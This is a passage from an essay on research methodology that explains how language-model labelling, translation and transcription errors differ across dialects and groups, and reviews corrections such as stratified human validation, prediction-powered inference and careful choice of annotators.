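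These results probably overstate performance on real interviews, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the transcripts, and they contained no translation or speech recognition errors. The study also comes from KoboToolbox, a data collection platform that offers AI-assisted coding.

### The choice of model and prompt

A researcher's choice of model and wording of the prompt can each change the conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

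The conclusion differed from the one based on human labels about 31% of the time with the most capable models and half the time with the smallest. The models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. In 94% of the comparisons where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. In 68% of the comparisons with a real difference, at least one combination reversed it. Prompt wording explained less than 1% of the overall variation in risk, so no style of prompt gave reliable protection. Changing the wording could still reverse an individual result.

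The 31% includes some fairly trivial disagreements. A result that just reaches statistical significance with human labels and just misses it with a model's labels counts as a wrong conclusion, and error rates near the significance threshold approached 70%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a researcher who tries several models on two dialects and keeps the one whose results look clearest may be choosing the one whose errors differ most between the dialects.

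Switching models doesn't necessarily help, because many share the same bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on 35 short texts, each in a standard English and an African American English version. On average, the models labelled the African American English versions as angry 15 percentage points more often than the standard English ones, as toxic 9 points more often, and as professional in tone 77 points less often.

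Törnberg didn't ask human readers, who might also find one version less professional. The texts were also written to contain many dialect features, so the gaps may be smaller for ordinary posts. But a study comparing anger in Black and white users' posts could easily find a difference that came only from the dialect.

### Markers of depression

A comparison between groups can mislead even if the software gets every word right, because the same words may indicate different things in each group. Many studies have found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) checked this in the Facebook posts of 868 Americans who had completed a standard depression questionnaire. Half were Black and half were white, and the two groups were similar in age and gender.

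White participants who were more depressed used these words more. Black participants used them more overall, but their use was not related to depression. Five groups of negative words, including words about self-criticism and not belonging, were also related to depression only among white participants.

Rai and colleagues then trained models to predict depression scores. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

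| Participants whose posts trained the model | Tested on white participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Even the best of these correlations is modest, but 0.13 is close to useless, since it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in scores. Training on Black participants' posts didn't help, so the usual remedy of collecting more data from the neglected group might not work here. The signs of depression may appear in other words, or in tone of voice and speaking rate, which Facebook posts don't record.

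A health agency that used such a model to track depression could therefore miss much of it among Black Americans. Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist who was not part of the study, told Science News that this would have profound implications for public health (*Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts*). If the agency instead counted uses of "I", it could overestimate depression among Black people, because they use the word more anyway.

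"I" words may not be a reliable marker of depression in other languages either. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant link between "I" words and the severity of depression in Korean patients. This may be because Korean speakers often leave out pronouns, though the patients' bipolar disorder may also have weakened the link. In *Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis*, "I" words weren't an important sign of depression in Chinese posts, where writers also often omit the subject.

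Machine translation would make this worse, because a researcher who counted "I" in the English version would partly be counting pronouns the software had added.

### Checking a random sample from each group

The most direct remedy is for people to label a random sample from each group without seeing the model's labels. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the recall and false positive rate needed for the correction formula. The sample must include posts the classifier didn't flag as well as those it did, because checking only flagged posts measures precision but not how many posts the classifier missed.

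This takes a lot of labelling when the category is rare. If 5% of posts are hateful, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 hateful ones, so a measured recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Sampling flagged posts at a higher rate reduces the labelling needed, but the researcher must then weight the results to allow for the uneven sampling.

A single sample of the whole collection can easily miss a problem in one group. Törnberg warns that the usual comparison with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal dialect bias. If 20 of 200 checked texts are in African American English and the model's "anger" rate for them is 15 percentage points too high, only three extra texts are affected. A researcher can sample more heavily from the smaller group, or repeat Törnberg's experiment by giving the model the same message in both varieties. The second method needs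 people who know both varieties well, because differences in formality or swearing would distort the result.

Checking software's output for some groups doesn't establish that it is accurate for others. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) used software to transcribe, translate and extract information from a workshop with five groups. It compared the extracted information with human analysis for two groups, found that they largely overlapped, and used the software for the other three. The comparison was a sensible precaution, but it can't show whether the software misunderstood anyone in those three groups.

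Researchers also need a fresh sample if they used the first one to improve the prompt. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) warns against treating agreement on the first sample as independent evidence of accuracy, since the researchers chose the prompt for its good results on those texts.

Finally, the researcher has to know which group each person belongs to. Asking participants is safer than guessing from their words, because guessing may have exaggerated the dialect gap in the studies of tweets.

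### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the hand-labelled sample to correct the model's result for the whole collection. In group B, the classifier flags 23.5% of all posts. In a random sample of 1,000 posts from the group, it flags 235, but people mark only 50 as hateful, so the classifier's rate is 18.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 18.5 points from 23.5% gives a corrected estimate of 5%, without a separate estimate of recall.

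The correction removes the bias even when the model is bad, but a bad model makes the estimate noisier. A refinement therefore gives the model's labels less weight where they are less informative. The table shows the margin of error for each group's share of hateful posts, calculated for 1,000 human labels per group and a very large number of model labels.

| Method | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
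| Human labels only | ±1.4 points | ±1.4 points |
| Human and model labels, full weight | ±1.0 | ±2.5 |
| Human and model labels, best weight | ±0.8 | ±1.3 |

Adding the weighted model labels to 1,000 human labels is as good as having about 2,600 human labels in group A and only about 1,150 in group B. The method removes the false gap, but it saves little labelling work in group B, whose posts the classifier handles badly.

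Design-based supervised learning, from Egami and colleagues, applies the same idea to regressions and other analyses of individual texts. The researcher decides in advance how likely each text is to be hand-labelled. If the chance is 1 in 10, the researcher multiplies the difference between the human and model labels for each chosen text by ten, because that text also represents nine others that nobody checked. Adding these multiplied differences to the model's labels gives corrected values for the analysis. This works only if the researcher knows the probabilities, so they can't choose texts because they look interesting or easy.

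*Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026), citing Egami and colleagues, reports that ignoring such errors can lead to substantial bias and misleading confidence intervals. But in Baumann and colleagues' tests, statistical corrections that brought false discoveries down to the intended rate also increased the share of real differences that went undetected, by up to 60 percentage points.

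Sometimes it is better to use only human labels. With 100 human labels and no model labels, false discoveries fell to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a correction. But a sample of 100 can detect only large differences, and even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. For a small community, there may not be enough data to settle the question.

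Researchers can also direct more of the human labelling to groups the model represents poorly. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) tried this in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, using ratings of politeness and offensiveness by people of different ages. Their software uses the first human ratings to find the groups where the model's errors are largest, then collects more ratings from those groups.

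For offensiveness, the confidence intervals based only on GPT-5.2's ratings contained a group's actual average 12% of the time when the model had no examples and 53% when it had some, compared with 95% for prediction-powered inference. For people aged 50 and over, the hardest group, the new method reduced the average error slightly, from 5.6 points to 5.2. Across all three age groups, though, its average error was 6.0 points, compared with 3.9 for ordinary random sampling. With a fixed budget, extra labels for one group mean fewer for the others. Mehrotra and colleagues studied age, so the gains for dialects could be larger or smaller.

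### Choosing the annotators

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. If annotators misread a dialect, the corrected estimate will reproduce their mistake, and its narrow margin of error will make it look more reliable than it is.

Researchers therefore need annotators who know the variety, and speaking the language isn't always enough. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) describes a set of tweets labelled for sexism. Only 73 of the 302 people who labelled the English tweets came from English-speaking countries, while 223 of the 347 who labelled the Spanish tweets came from Spanish-speaking countries. Annotators were less likely to label the English tweets sexist. They may have missed some idioms, but Spanish grammar also marks gender more openly, which could make sexism easier to see.

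Members of a community often disagree, as they did about reclaimed slurs, so a researcher shouldn't replace their answers with a majority vote too early. If three of five annotators find a post offensive, recording 60% keeps information that the label "offensive" loses. Mehrotra and colleagues' method keeps differences between groups by estimating a separate average for each group of annotators. It needs several labels per text and enough annotators in every group, which is hard to arrange for a small community.

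Asking a language model to answer as a member of the group is cheaper but much less reliable. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested this on three English tasks and found that it improved results for groups whose judgements the models already matched well and worsened them for the rest. The paper concludes that such prompts shouldn't replace recruiting annotators from the groups concerned.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) argues for using models when the alternative is an annotator from outside the group. An older annotator guessing how young people would judge the slang word "slay" may rely too heavily on the few young people they know, while a model has learned from text by many more. This argument is reasonable for common groups with plenty of text online, but much weaker for speakers of Fongbe or Quechua. It also gives no reason to prefer a model to annotators who belong to the group.

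### Going back to the original

No statistical correction can restore a detail that is missing from every text the annotators read. If annotators work from the same faulty translation as the model, both will give the same wrong label and the check will show perfect agreement. At least some annotators therefore need to read the original or listen to the recording.

Pronouns deserve particular attention. In *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025), human reviewers found that language models' translations often left out pronouns for people or turned singular ones into plurals. The "we" in the Afghan woman's asylum statement was the same kind of mistake.

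*FAIR* (2025), a study of competitive programmers, shows a workable way to combine machine translation with human review. About 17% of the long questionnaire answers contained text in languages other than English. GPT-4o translated this text where necessary, bilingual researchers reviewed the translations, and coders could read the original alongside the English for important passages. Knowing Mandarin also helped in the interviews, where a researcher from mainland China and a Taiwanese contestant used different Mandarin terms for the same data structure. A reader relying on a literal translation might have thought they were discussing two different things.

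A team without a bilingual member will have to hire a bilingual checker, which can be difficult for a language with few speakers. If the team can pay for only a few hours, they are probably best spent checking a random sample of passages and every passage the team plans to quote. For recordings, the checker also needs to know whether the transcript should keep pauses and repetitions.

### Reporting errors by group

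A study that uses automatic labels should report recall and false positive rates for each group, along with the number of texts people checked. For speech, it should also give each group's word error rate. Readers can then correct the study's reported shares of labelled texts themselves.

Many researchers still use language models to label data without validating the labels. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using the models to label social science data. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, 48 disregarded validation. Baumann's team suggests that researchers register their choice of model and prompt before the analysis and report every combination they try.

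Full reporting makes a study easier to repeat, though not always exactly. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), small differences in settings, wording or computing environment can change a model's output. Error rates also depend on the texts they were measured on, so a false positive rate from political tweets may be quite wrong for a support forum, even if the same people write in both.

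### Material that would otherwise go unread

For a small project, labelling everything by hand is often simpler than taking all these precautions. The methodological guide notes that it can also cost less once researchers count the time they spend learning and testing the software.

For larger collections, the realistic alternative to a language model may be a hurried reading by untrained staff, or no reading at all. Marston and colleagues report that humanitarian organisations routinely gather more interviews and comments than their staff can analyse. The best models in their test matched the human standard on 87% to 93% of transcripts, and they think this may be more consistent than routine human coding in many organisations. Unread complaints can't influence decisions, which puts people who write in less common languages at a particular disadvantage if their messages wait longest.

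Automatic labels can also make a careful human analysis more precise. Ashwin and colleagues used small classifiers to apply the sociologists' codes to interviews that nobody had coded. The estimated differences between refugees and hosts were similar to those from the hand-coded interviews alone, but had much narrower margins of error.

Marston and colleagues suggest concentrating human review where models do worst. People would check all transcripts coded as discrimination, physical safety, income or water and sanitation, and only spot-check those coded as food or medical treatment. Organisations that can't send sensitive interviews to an outside company could run an open model on their own computers, although the one the researchers consider most suitable, gpt-oss-120b, is weak at recognising discrimination.

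A complaint of discrimination that the model missed will be among the transcripts coded as something else, so the spot checks have to be random and large enough to find such cases. The housing charity with several hundred tenant interviews would face the same problem. If its Spanish-speaking staff listened to every interview labelled "abuse", they would find the tenant whose *no* had disappeared. To find tenants whose abuse the software had missed, they would also have to listen to a random selection of the interviews labelled "no abuse".
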